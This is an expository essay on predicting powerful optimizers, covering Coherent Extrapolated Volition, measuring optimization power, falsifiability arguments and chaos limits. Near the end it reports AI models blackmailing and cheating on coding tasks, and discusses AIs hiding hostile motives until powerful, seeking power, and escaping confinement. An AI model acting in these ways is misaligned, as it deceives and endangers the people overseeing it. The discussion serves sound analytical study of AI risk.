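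One reader doubted that anyone could be justified in expecting a surprise to be pleasant. He argued that most people enjoy sharing good news, so news that someone deliberately withholds is more likely to be bad. Another reader replied that games and stories are exceptions, because people routinely hold back good news in them. Whether missing details are a bad sign depends on why they are missing. If onlookers lack the details only because they can't work out what an optimizer will do, their ignorance is not evidence about whether the result will be good. The first reader's argument has some merit when the optimizer could explain its plan but doesn't.

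### Specifying how to choose

Five years earlier, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) had proposed a way to aim a very powerful AI at good outcomes without describing any of them. It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. His *decision* is box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would ask for that box if he knew where the diamond was. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him.

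The proposal extends this to everybody now alive and to much harder questions than the location of a diamond. The AI would model each person and estimate what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, had become more like the person they wish to be, and had grown in these ways together with other people. It would then look for wishes that these improved versions share. In Arbital's example, nearly everybody would still want not to be turned into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that, but opinions on pizza toppings would remain scattered, so it should not interfere with them.

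Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people share them. Yudkowsky wrote that a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a minor and muddled one held by 60 per cent. If people's extrapolated wishes were too chaotic to yield an answer, the project should fail visibly and safely rather than have the AI guess.

People who disagree about the right outcome might still accept such a procedure. Arbital gives the example of two physicists, one who believes that an electron has a mass of 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and one who believes it is 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams. Neither wants an AI with the other's number built in, or with a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ grams. But they could agree to build an AI that finds the mass by weighing evidence according to the rules of probability. Similarly, Yudkowsky intended his procedure only as a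 starting point, meant "to ask what solution we want". The answer might be a different procedure, or no AI at all.

The wording of the procedure can still decide a great deal. Nick Bostrom had suggested handling conflicts between ethical theories through bargaining in a kind of parliament, and in his original version each member has a random chance of becoming dictator if there is no deal. In a note added to the Arbital entry in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted an objection from Thomas Cederborg. Suppose that 1 per cent of people sincerely want everybody else to live in hell, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the other 99 per cent, the value of having no deal is

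0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01,

which is worse than receiving nothing at all. They would therefore accept a deal that gave them nothing, and the 1 per cent could take the entire future. Yudkowsky commented that people who might overlook this, possibly including himself, are not reliably clever enough to carry out his proposal.

### Why not write down the good outcome?

A designer could instead decide what a good future looks like and build an AI to produce it. Yudkowsky objected that designers make mistakes and leave things out. He compared such a design to giving the AI Ten Commandments. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, and he wrote the value people place on an outcome as a sum of parts, U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on. Even if ten commandments captured the first ten parts fairly well, the AI would completely ignore U₁₁ to U₂₄₅. He predicted that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights himself,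 he would get at least three wrong.

Fixing the details also limits the result to what the designer can imagine. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* does not put it this way, but this follows from what Yudkowsky says about chess. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), in *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, write that Deep Blue's programmers "necessarily sacrificed" their ability to predict its specific play to get a superhuman player. A designer who specifies every detail of a future keeps that ability, but gets at most the best future she has thought of. Arbital suggests that ancient Greeks in this position would have asked for glorious deaths in battle.

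To put the point generally, let R be the set of outcomes that the optimizer can reach, and let I be the part of R that the designer can imagine. Since I lies inside R,

best outcome in R ≥ best outcome in I.

The best option in a set is at least as good as the best option in any part of it. The two are equally good only if the designer has already thought of an option that nothing in R surpasses, which is unlikely in a rich domain.

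Likewise, the worst outcome in R is at least as bad as the worst in I. A designer who restricts the AI to futures she has imagined gives up the best surprises and, if the restriction works, avoids the worst ones too. Whether this is worthwhile depends on *p*, the probability that the preferences are right. The restriction gives up a lot when *p* is high, but it may be the most valuable part of the design when *p* is low.

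Yudkowsky was wary of surprises in his first draft of the procedure. He wrote that if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot comprehend, that might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but it would be a poor reason to fill everybody's life with them. He wanted much more agreement and predictability before the AI did something incomprehensible on our behalf than before it prevented something we would regret. Later in the same essay he made these rules optional, because he feared they would make it too hard to improve on the programmers' first attempt.

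### Wanting to see the plan

Several readers of the 2009 post, among them a game designer and a game developer, thought Yudkowsky was wrong about the game because players who can't see what is coming make choices they later regret. A player might discover at level 10 that learning to fly required spending two points on agility before level 6. One reader compared this to attending a college that does not publish its graduation requirements. Yudkowsky replied that the problem was games with permanent choices and a single route to each goal, and that a better design would offer several. Another reader suggested letting players rearrange their skills with little penalty.

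As the exchange illustrates, people can safely enjoy not knowing what is coming when they can correct their choices later. If they are about to give a powerful optimizer control of the future and may not be able to take it back, the player's reason for asking what lies ahead applies to them much more strongly.

People also value planning for its own sake. One reader said that when others know his future and won't tell him, he feels no excitement, only a lack of control over his life. Another reads plot summaries instead of watching films and plans as much of a holiday as he can in advance, because he feels that life brings enough real surprises already. Some years later, a reader revisiting the post asked whether research hadn't shown that people get more total enjoyment from holidays they plan ahead. The commenter named no study, but the suggestion is plausible and compatible with Yudkowsky's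 claim, because he was comparing the pleasure people feel at the moment they receive a gift. If an unexpected weekend away is worth 10 units of enjoyment when it comes, and a planned one is worth 8 plus 4 more from weeks of looking forward to it, the planned weekend gives more enjoyment in total, even though the surprise is more enjoyable when it comes.

People differ in how much they want to know about their future. One player gave up an online game because she kept anticipating future abilities and could not enjoy the ones she had. A good outcome by her standards would leave her unaware of things that the holiday planner would want to know, so an optimizer that shared human preferences would have to treat the two differently.

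Yudkowsky gave planning and consent a large place in his proposal. He thought a person should claim to act on a friend's volition only as far as the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's decision stands. Yudkowsky hoped for a future with a small set of background rules that people could learn in a reasonable time and use to predict and shape their world. They could plan their lives without knowing what their lives would bring. He could even accept giving control of the world to a volition that nobody could comprehend, as long as there was a comprehensible reason for doing so.

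Yudkowsky was less sure whether anybody should see the result before agreeing to it. One option was a "Last Judge", who would look at the outcome that the AI predicted and answer only yes or no. The programmers could stop the project but not adjust it to their taste: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." The judge might veto even a very good future, because Yudkowsky expected something in it to horrify people alive today. Arbital's ancient Greeks, for example, would be appalled by a future without glorious deaths in battle. But if they refused on principle to look, and had made an error in the procedure, their world might be turned into paperclips.

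### An architect and a surgeon

People already delegate to experts whose work they could not do themselves, and their reasons for trusting those experts vary from case to case. A woman who commissions an architect to design her house might specify the site, the budget and the number of bedrooms, and hope for something she would not have thought of. She does not need much faith in the architect's taste, because she will see drawings and perhaps a model before construction starts. If she dislikes the staircase, the architect can redraw it in a few hours. She can also visit the architect's earlier buildings and ask the owners how they like living there. She can't check the load on the beams, so she relies on engineers and building inspectors for that.

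Later she needs to have her appendix removed. The surgeon explains the operation, its main risks and the alternatives, and she consents. She does not approve each cut, because she will be unconscious and couldn't judge the cuts anyway. If the surgeon finds something unexpected, he will have to change his plan without asking her. He may need to be inventive, but she wants no surprises in the result. Her trust is reasonable because the aim is narrow and they plainly share it. Surgeons have also performed the operation on many people, so she can learn how often it goes wrong. This surgeon could also lose his licence, which gives her another reason to trust him.

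An AI that carried out humanity's extrapolated volition would resemble the architect, because its clients would leave the result open and hope for something better than they could have described, but also the surgeon, because they could not follow its work and might be unable to undo it. The clients would therefore have reason to ask for both drawings and a record of earlier successes. A Last Judge offers only a very limited form of the drawings, because it allows one look and one answer. The first such AI would have no record on tasks of that size. Arbital recommends giving the first advanced AI a limited and relatively simple task instead, closer to an appendix operation than to designing a house, and leaving extrapolated volition for a later one.

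## The objection that the claim cannot be tested

A forecaster who says that an optimizer will do something nobody can foresee, and that the result will be good, should be able to say what would show that she was wrong. Critics doubt that she can, for three reasons. First, they argue that calling an optimizer "intelligent" explains nothing. Second, they say that people call an optimizer superior because it succeeds, so forecasting its success is circular. Third, they object that a believer can excuse any disaster as a good outcome that we are too limited to recognize.

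### Intelligence as another word for magic

The blogger XiXiDu complained in *The Futility of Intelligence* (2012) that people use "intelligence" as an explanation when it is only a label, and he proposed two tests. The first is to delete the word, so that "The AI will take over the world by using its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology" becomes "The AI will take over the world by inventing nanotechnology", which seems to lose nothing. The second is to replace the word with "magic" and check whether anybody would expect anything different, which he thought nobody would. If he was right, the capability premise is empty, because "the optimizer is intelligent enough to succeed" is no more informative than "the optimizer will succeed by magic".

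One reader answered by comparing "intelligent" with "fast". If a cheetah won a race because it was fast, it did not win because of a head start or because the other animals weren't trying. Likewise, if General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent, he did not win them through larger numbers, better weapons or luck. These explanations also lead us to expect different results next time. A fast cheetah should still win without the head start, and a general who relied on numbers should start losing when the armies are equal.

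Another reader pointed out that the deletion test works only because the example already names the invention. Suppose the example said instead that the AI will use its intelligence to take over the world in a way no human can foresee. Hardly any of the countless things we can't foresee end with an AI in charge of the world. Something about the AI has to lead it to one of those few, and we need a word for it.

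The word still doesn't explain how the AI finds those few. A third reader compared it to "iron ore" before modern chemistry, when people could say only that it was a rock that looked a certain way and yielded iron. That explained nothing about the iron, but a smelter who knew which rocks to collect could predict that they would yield iron, and he would be proved wrong if one didn't.

Telling intelligence from luck is harder. One commenter imagined a general who wins four evenly matched battles in a row and declares himself a genius. One average general in sixteen would do the same by chance. If we had thought him equally likely to be average or a genius who always wins, the four victories would raise the chance that he is a genius to 16/17, or 94 per cent. But if only one general in a hundred is a genius, they would raise it to just 14 per cent. We may also have noticed this general only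 because he won. The commenter compared him to the funds that investment companies advertise after starting many and quietly closing those that did badly.

Naming the general first and counting only the battles he fights afterwards avoids this problem. Four more victories would then raise the probability from 14 to 72 per cent.

### Success as the definition of superiority

The charge of circularity is that we call Kasparov the stronger player because he wins and then explain his wins by his strength. The problem is worse when we also have to infer the optimizer's goals. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, note that any sequence of decisions maximizes *some* utility function, if the function can be complicated enough. An observer who infers preferences from results will therefore conclude that every system always achieves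 its goals.

In chess, the answer is that Kasparov's strength comes from games he has already played and the forecast is about games he hasn't. A vast set of final positions would falsify "Kasparov wins", as Yudkowsky wrote in *Belief in Intelligence*. The Elo rating system lets us say by how much such a forecast can fail. A player whose rating is *d* points above her opponent's has an expected score per game of

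E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a lead of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and she should score about 91 points in 100 games. If the games are independent and none is drawn, the standard deviation of her total is √(100 × 0.91 × 0.09), or about 2.9 points. A score of 50 would be some 14 standard deviations too low, and nobody could put that down to bad luck. Draws would make the spread narrower still.

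| Rating lead | Expected score in 100 games | Standard deviation | How far a score of 50 falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64 | 4.8 | 2.9 standard deviations |
| 200 | 76 | 4.3 | 6.1 standard deviations |
| 400 | 91 | 2.9 | 14.2 standard deviations |

Ratings also predict the results of matches between players who have never played each other. Suppose Anna's rating is 200 points above Ben's and Ben's is 200 points above Carla's. Each lead corresponds to odds of about 3.16 to 1, and multiplying them gives odds of 10 to 1 that Anna will beat Carla. Anna's past wins don't guarantee that this forecast will hold, because Carla might have a style that Anna handles badly.

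### Measuring power in bits

Most activities have no rating system. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed a measure that should work, at least in theory, for any of them. Rank all the possible outcomes by the optimizer's preferences, find what share of them are at least as good as the one it achieved, and take the logarithm:

power in bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good / all possible outcomes).

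An outcome in the top 1 in 1,000 scores about 10 bits, and each further bit halves the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good. In the drive to the airport, one route in 243 was right, so the friend who arrives scores log₂ 243, or 7.9 bits. A driver who gets lost scores zero, because every route turns out at least as well as missing the flight. Yudkowsky used a logarithm because these fractions are often extremely small. Somebody shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

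We can avoid circularity by applying the measure to some problems and predicting the outcome of others. Suppose the friend has driven his passenger to 20 addresses she chose and scored nearly 8 bits each time. She now gives him a twenty-first address and predicts that he will get there. If he fails, she will have overestimated him.

Yudkowsky compared this to costs and revenue. The onlooker uses some of her evidence to establish that there is an optimizer, some to work out what it wants, and some to estimate how powerful it is. Only the further evidence that these conclusions predict counts as profit. Suppose someone has tossed a coin 30 times. We could claim that a hidden mind wanted exactly the sequence that came up, which would give it 30 bits of power. But specifying that sequence takes 30 bits, so we have gained nothing, and we still can't predict the next toss. The passenger, by contrast,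 has to describe her friend's aim only once ("he takes me where I ask"), and that description then saves her almost 8 bits on every trip.

A fairly good result can also count against the claim that an optimizer is very powerful. One reader observed that if every optimizer that powerful would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that no such optimizer was at work, even though chance produces a result that good only once in 1,024 tries. Someone who predicts astonishing results from a superintelligence and gets only respectable ones should therefore doubt that the system is as capable as they assumed.

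### What the measure takes for granted

To calculate the number of bits, we need a *baseline*, which gives the probability of each outcome without the optimizer. Treating all outcomes as equally likely is the simplest choice, but often a bad one. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) instead uses the probability that a result at least this good would have happened by default. If road signs guide half of all strangers to the airport, the friend's arrival counts as 1 bit rather than 7.9.

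A commenter on that post thought that finding the right default was the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but to measure the difference we must already know how likely tacos are to turn up in each place. Nobody has such figures for the future of humanity. If people had an even chance of reaching an equally good future by themselves, an optimizer that brings it about has done 1 bit of optimization, compared with about 20 bits if their chance was one in a million.

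We must also fix the *preference ordering* before we look at the results. Another commenter imagined a ball that rolls down a hill and gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one. We could define the ball's preferences by where it usually stops and then credit it with satisfying them, but he admitted that this "gets a bit circular".

The formula also ignores the number of attempts, as a reader of Yudkowsky's post complained. Someone who tries 1,000 times at random has a 63 per cent chance of hitting a one-in-1,000 target at least once. If she hits it, she scores the same 10 bits as someone who succeeds on the first try, so an honest record has to include the failures.

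Even an honest record helps only if the new problems resemble the old ones. In the discussion of XiXiDu's post, one participant suspected that ability does not carry over very far, since a general and a chess player need to know different things. Another replied that a dog would make a terrible general, chess player, mathematician and cook, however long anyone trained it. Some ability surely does carry over, but the example doesn't show how far a record on small, familiar tasks supports a forecast about a vast and unfamiliar one.

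Finally, a high score supports the capability premise but not the preference premise. The passenger learned something about her friend's preferences only because she chose the addresses herself. If he had chosen them, she would have learned from 20 successful trips that he could drive, but nothing about whether he would take her to her flight.

### The gardener nobody can detect

The complaint about excuses has a famous parallel in the philosophy of religion. In Antony Flew's parable in *Theology & Falsification* (1950), two explorers find a jungle clearing full of flowers and weeds, and one says that a gardener must tend it. They keep watch and see nobody, so he says that the gardener is invisible. They put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds but find nothing, so he says that the gardener is also intangible and scentless. The other explorer finally asks how such a gardener differs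 from no gardener at all.

Flew thought believers often treat God's love this way. When a child is dying of inoperable throat cancer, they say that God's love is not like human love, or that it is inscrutable. Each qualification protects the belief from one more piece of evidence, until the belief no longer rules anything out. He called this "the death by a thousand qualifications", and he asked believers what would have to happen for them to admit that God does not love us.

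Suppose people expect good surprises from an optimizer that supposedly has the right preferences, and it empties the cities. The people it has moved are miserable. Its defenders say that it sees further than we do and that those people will understand in time. If the defenders would say something similar whatever happened, they are no longer making a forecast.

But sometimes the excuse is correct, as when a grandmaster has a good reason for a baffling queen sacrifice. Wykstra (1984), in *The humean obstacle to evidential arguments from suffering*, proposed a way to tell when our failure to see a reason is evidence that none exists. He was answering the philosopher William Rowe, who had argued that some suffering seems to serve no greater good and that this is evidence against God. Wykstra held that people may say "there appears to be no reason" only if they can reasonably believe that things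 would probably look different to them if there were one. A doctor who sees no virus on a needle can't conclude that the needle is clean, because a contaminated needle would look the same.

In terms of probability, failing to see a reason favours "there is none" over "there is one" by the ratio

P(we see no reason | there is none) / P(we see no reason | there is one).

The numerator is about 1. If we would overlook an existing reason 95 per cent of the time, the ratio is about 1/0.95, or 1.05, and our failure to find one is almost no evidence that none exists. If we would overlook it only 10 per cent of the time, the ratio is about 10.

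A queen sacrifice in chess fails Wykstra's condition, because an amateur would probably see no point in it even if it were brilliant. The end of the game meets the condition, because she can tell whether the grandmaster's king is in checkmate. She may therefore excuse any number of strange moves, which is all Yudkowsky's argument requires, but she can't excuse a lost game. Excusing the loss too would give up the part of the claim that could be wrong.

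*Rowe's Defense of the Evidential POE (Response to Wykstra)* (2014) summarises Rowe's reply to Wykstra. God's existence would not imply that the goods that justify suffering lie beyond our knowledge, so that further claim needs its own support. The point applies at least as strongly to an optimizer. If the optimizer ranks outcomes as we do, and we value health, company and freedom, we should expect most of the benefits to be visible. A defender who says that they are all hidden is adding an assumption that fits poorly with the preference premise.

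If we excuse an apparent disaster as a possible success in disguise, we also have to doubt that apparent successes are real. And as with the forecasts of Kasparov's game, a success can't raise our confidence in the optimizer if no disaster could have lowered it.

In *A response to Flew on religion and falsifiability* (2026), the physicist Andrew Steane, a Christian, agrees with Flew that anyone who recommends a claim should be ready to say what would refute it, and he sets out to list what would make him abandon his own commitment. But he objects to Flew's parable because the explorers only watch the plot, whereas real people are already working in it and can't wait for complete evidence before deciding how to live. People deciding whether to build a powerful optimizer would be in much the same position. They can say beforehand what would change their minds, but they may have to choose before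 it could happen.

### What a fair test would need

People can test the forecast that an optimizer will produce a good outcome if they fix the standard of success beforehand, can check the result, and can repeat the trial. Armstrong and his co-authors show what happens when the standard is loose. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published a long list of predictions for 2009. Nine volunteers later assessed 172 of them, and 42 per cent of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true", which is quite impressive for such specific predictions. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned gave him much higher scores, 102 out of 108 or 127 out of 147, which shows how much the result depends on who does the marking.

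| | 100 chess games | Appendix operations | The future of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fixed beforehand? | Yes, by the rules | Largely: the patient recovers | No agreed ranking of outcomes |
| Result checkable? | At once, by anybody who knows the rules | Usually within weeks | Perhaps only after generations, by people whom the optimizer may have changed |
| Repeated trials? | Yes | Yes, on many patients | One |

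Armstrong and colleagues also reproduce a list of conditions under which experts judge well or badly. Experts do well on repetitive tasks with feedback, where people expect some errors, and badly on unique tasks without feedback, where people expect few. Predicting the outcome of an optimizer that shapes the whole future is the second kind of task in all three respects.

Even a single trial provides some evidence. Suppose we can't decide whether a player is 400 points stronger than her opponent or equal to him, and she loses one game. The loss had a probability of 0.09 if she is stronger and 0.5 if they are equal, so it favours equality by more than 5 to 1. One clearly bad future would be evidence against an optimizer in the same way, but it may then be too late to use what we have learned, whereas we can replace a player who loses a game.

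We may be able to extract a smaller, more testable prediction from the claim. Armstrong and his co-authors do this with the philosopher J. R. Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem that artificial intelligence was impossible. They couldn't test that conclusion, but they could draw a weaker prediction from the intuition behind it, that self-reference would cause trouble for advanced AIs. We might similarly predict from Yudkowsky's argument that optimizers with good records will solve new problems of the same kind, by methods that experts did not expect. Anyone can test this wherever there is an agreed way of scoring the solutions. If the prediction held, that would support the capability premise but add little support for the forecast about humanity's future.

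### The same dispute about a bad surprise

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares used the same reasoning to predict a bad outcome for humanity. They claim that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods. They expect its preferences to be unlike ours and practically impossible to predict, and they expect it to beat us by means that nobody can name beforehand. Apart from the premise about preferences, this is the argument about Kasparov with humanity in the place of his losing opponent.

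Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the website of their AI company, Mechanize, called the book's case "functionally unfalsifiable" and closer to theology than to science. They wanted a theory that also made testable predictions about earlier and weaker systems, and they could not find one. They did not demand that Yudkowsky and Soares produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence. They added that Yudkowsky and Soares had not foreseen today's language models, or how easily people would get them to behave in a friendly way, and had then said their theory was compatible with both.

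The book's online supplement offers as evidence six kinds of behaviour that it attributes to "alien drives", including blackmail by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks and the antisemitic outbursts of the chatbot Grok. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all too human. This is a fair objection, because if a theory of alien drives and a theory of human-like drives both predict such behaviour, observing it can't help us choose between them. For the same reason, the behaviour doesn't establish the "human drives" theory that they prefer.

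Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to friendly behaviour. Developers train language models until they sound friendly, so a model would sound friendly whatever its motives were. Similarly, Wykstra's doctor would see no germs on the needle whether or not there were any. Barnett and his co-authors reply that the same argument would apply to a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office, since a poisoner would bring them too, yet no sensible person suspects poison.

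We trust a colleague who brings in cookies because we have long experience of colleagues, not because of the cookies. If one colleague in a million is a poisoner, and poisoners bake as often as everyone else, the chance that this one is a poisoner is one in a million both before and after we see the cookies. With AI systems, the two sides disagree about the starting probability, and evidence that fits both theories equally well doesn't change either side's estimate.

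The essay's better evidence is that millions of people use AI systems every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and as of November 2025 had rarely if ever caught one plotting to kill everybody. This is good evidence only if hostile motives would show while a system is still too weak to win. Yudkowsky and Soares think such motives might well stay hidden, because many different goals could lead an AI to act friendly now and behave very differently once it had more power.

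The two sides also disagree about how many chances people will get. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that all the testing happens before an AI is able to defeat us, and that the solution then has to work on the first attempt. Barnett and his co-authors expect no sharp line between AIs that can defeat us and AIs that cannot. They write that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to just switch off but could not conquer the world, and that AIs will pass through a similar middle range in which people can notice and correct problems. Their essay soon drew a point-by-point commentary on the forum LessWrong, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. One reader there conceded that people were slowly getting better at aligning weak models but denied that this eliminated the one critical try.

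The book's claim is falsifiable, since it would be false if somebody built a superintelligence by current methods and people survived. But this test would come too late to guide the decision to build one, and if the claim is true, nobody will be left to record the result. The forecast that a superintelligence with the right preferences would produce a good surprise also can't be tested before that decision, so the lack of an early test is no reason to prefer either claim. Barnett and his co-authors have one advantage, because their prediction that people will notice and fix the faults of moderately powerful systems could turn out to be false while there is still time to act.

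Pessimists could make early predictions too. Many of them argue that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power, which would let us predict part of its behaviour without knowing what it wants. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in this argument but warns that it may not predict much, because we often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing something about its goals. The prediction is more informative for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, but testing it on them would also be the most dangerous.

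## The objection that the argument proves too much

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would also establish something absurd. Critics say this of Yudkowsky's argument for two reasons. First, if anything with unpredictable steps and a predictable end is an optimizer, a pinball machine seems to be one. Second, if a superior mind can always succeed by some strategy that nobody has thought of, people can credit it with any feat, even an impossible one.

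### Pinball machines and thermostats

One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected to its example of a drive to the airport. He wrote that a pinball's path off all the bumpers is hard to calculate, yet everybody knows the ball will end up in the hole, and he asked whether gravity is "really such a genius".

Other readers replied with ways to distinguish the ball from Kasparov. One argued that the odds for each step are enough to predict where the ball ends up, but not the result of Kasparov's game. Another imagined raising the hole or putting a barrier around it. The ball would then stop somewhere else, whereas a friend driving to the airport who finds a road closed takes another road there.

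A third reply was that water flowing under gravity never runs uphill a little so that it can run downhill a lot later, but a driver may head away from the airport to reach the motorway, and a chess player may give up her queen to force checkmate. Somebody objected that superfluids do this, since they can creep up the walls of a container. The answer was that even a superfluid does not jump to a higher energy state in order to reach a lower one afterwards.

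Readers also disagreed about the size of the target. One argued that nature constantly optimizes for entropy, and that this is why pinballs fall and gases expand. Another replied that predicting an increase in entropy means being 99.9999 per cent sure of landing in a class that contains 99.9999 per cent of all states. On Yudkowsky's measure, hitting that target takes −log₂(0.999999), or about 0.0000014 bits of optimization, compared with 7.9 bits for the friend who found the one right route in 243.

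Another reader raised a harder case by comparing a thermostat to the driver. He argued from control theory, the engineering of systems that correct their own errors. If he sets his thermostat to 20°C, he can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room.

The thermostat does resemble the driver in one respect, which is that the odds of its individual actions don't determine the result. Suppose that every hour the weather pushes the room up or down by 1 degree, each with probability ½, and the device then heats or cools the room by 1 degree to undo the change. An onlooker who knows nothing about the weather gives heating and cooling a ½ chance each. Now replace the device with one that tosses a coin to choose between them. Her forecasts of its actions are the same, but the room's temperature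 now wanders. Each hour adds two random steps of 1 degree, so after 50 hours the standard deviation is √(50 × 2), or 10 degrees. By contrast, a pinball whose bounces we drew at random from the right odds would still fall down the hole.

| | Pinball | Thermostat | Friend driving to the airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the odds for each step already give the result? | Yes | No | No |
| Does it take detours? | No | No | Yes |
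| Is the target small compared with what would happen anyway? | No | Yes | Yes |

Because a simple thermostat takes no detours, anyone who can read the thermometer can predict its every action, whereas an amateur who sees the whole chessboard can still have no idea what Kasparov will do. Control theory explains why a result can be steadier than the actions that produce it, but a simple thermostat is not an example of a *creative* surprise.

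The reader's objection weakens part of Yudkowsky's claim. If household devices combine unpredictable actions with predictable results, the combination is neither mysterious nor a sign of great intelligence. But the reader also concedes that such forecasts are sound and that people rely on them every day. A critic who accepts the thermostat example can't dismiss the forecast about Kasparov as a disguised appeal to magic.

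He summed up the Kasparov case by writing that, knowing Kasparov can defeat ordinary masters, "we can predict that he will". The claim that Kasparov can defeat them includes both the capability premise and the attainability premise. Suppose a room loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the outside air, and its heater supplies at most 2,000 watts. The heater can keep the room at most 20 degrees warmer than the outside air. On a night of −10°C the room will reach only 10°C, and even the best thermostat could do no better than leave the heater on.

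### Goals that no skill can reach

Someone might claim that a superintelligence would travel faster than light by a method we haven't thought of. Critics distrust this kind of claim because the same could be said of any other feat. But the claim leaves out the attainability premise. Skill makes success likely only if there is some way to succeed, and in some cases we know there is none.

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is the simplest case. Players can fill the nine squares in at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders. A computer can check them all and show that either player can force a draw. The right forecast is therefore a draw, even when the most intelligent player conceivable faces a merely competent opponent. *Strong uncontainability*, an entry in the Arbital encyclopedia, accepts this limit, at least when there is no real-world opponent to manipulate.

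Such games are not rich domains, so they leave no room for surprise. Besides the condition about undiscovered strategies, the entry *Rich domain* requires that the known rules not let us easily set absolute bounds on what anyone can achieve. Chess doesn't fully meet this second condition, since anyone who knows the rules can see that a lone king can never deliver checkmate.

The real world is much larger than chess, but it has known rules too. Chemical reactions leave atomic nuclei unchanged, so no sequence of them will turn lead into gold. We can say this without listing the sequences, just as we can rule out a win for the lone king without listing the games.

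But a real game of noughts and crosses has a human opponent. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* points out that a player in a real game of chess could win by bribing the opponent with candy, drugging or shooting him, or switching the pieces when he isn't looking. The entry argues that almost every real problem is rich in this way, because most things interact with many others. This seems to revive the objection, since nobody can list all the ways to interfere with a person.

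But being unable to rule out a feat doesn't give us a reason to expect it. A fuller draft of *Rich domain* explains that its definition leans towards caution because it is meant for people who want to confine a dangerous AI, and they should assume that the AI may find the smallest hole in their reasoning. The mere possibility of an escape can justify stronger confinement. Someone who hopes that an optimizer will cure a disease needs a reason to think a cure is likely, and being unable to prove that no cure exists doesn't provide one.

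### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Even where no law forbids an outcome, a planner may be unable to aim at it. In the AI Impacts post *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson look for tasks where even unlimited intelligence would gain little over human intelligence. Some are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly, such as noughts and crosses. Others are so hard that nobody can do them well. Weather simulations, for example, become useless after about ten days, when the past climate of the place is a better guide.

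*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a companion essay (Heninger, 2023), calculates such a limit for an idealised flat, frictionless pinball table. Three disks of radius R = 2 cm stand in a triangle, with gaps of at least L = 5 cm between them. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

Let *b* be the distance by which the ball's path misses the centre of a disk. The ball strikes the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ, so a small error *db* in the path produces an error in the angle of

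dθ = db / (R cos θ).

The ball leaves at the same angle at which it arrived, which doubles the error in its direction to 2dθ. It then travels at least a distance L to the next disk, and by that time the planned path and the actual one are at least

2L dθ = (2L / R cos θ) × db ≥ (2L/R) × db

apart, because cos θ is never more than 1. With these measurements, 2L/R is 5. Every bounce multiplies the error by at least five, and after N bounces it is at least 5ᴺ times the original.

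Suppose the player could place the ball to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ m. Twelve bounces multiply the error by 5¹², or about 244 million, which makes it 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball aimed at the centre of the next disk might miss it. Quantum mechanics prevents any useful improvement in the placement, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain.

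Extra precision therefore helps very little. With a launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, the error exceeds the disk's radius at the fourth bounce. Making the launcher a million times more accurate only delays this until the twelfth. If somebody claimed that a superintelligence could launch a ball to make thirty bounces of its choosing, we could reject the claim without knowing anything about the superintelligence.

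Heninger's table is therefore a counterexample to the claim that enough intelligence can do anything. But his essay, *You can’t predict a game of pinball*, also describes how professionals avoid the parts of the table where the ball's motion is chaotic. They catch the ball on a flipper and hit it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong copy thought control usually works this way, because it is foolish to rely on brilliance to escape a situation you could have avoided.

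A player who could correct the ball on the way would do better still. If she nudged it back to within 0.1 mm of the planned path after every bounce, the minimum fivefold growth would produce an error of only about 0.5 mm by the next disk, and errors would not build up from bounce to bounce. The thermostat likewise keeps a room at 20°C next month without a weather forecast. Chaos limits plans fixed in advance much more than plans that can be corrected along the way.

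*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* makes the same objection to the argument from chaos. The premises of that argument are that planning requires prediction and that chaotic systems, which are common, are unpredictable. If this showed that a superintelligence was impossible, it would show that people were impossible too. The essay adds that a planner can sometimes remove the chaos. A double pendulum swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. To show that a superintelligence could do little more than people can, a critic would have to show that people have already found nearly all the exploitable regularities.

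Readers of Heninger and Johnson's post pointed out that correction has limits too. It stops working when the planner loses contact with the system, and it works badly against other agents who react faster, because they can cancel each small push before it grows. An optimizer that must act once and then wait thirty years can't make corrections, so it is in the same position as the player who has just launched her ball.

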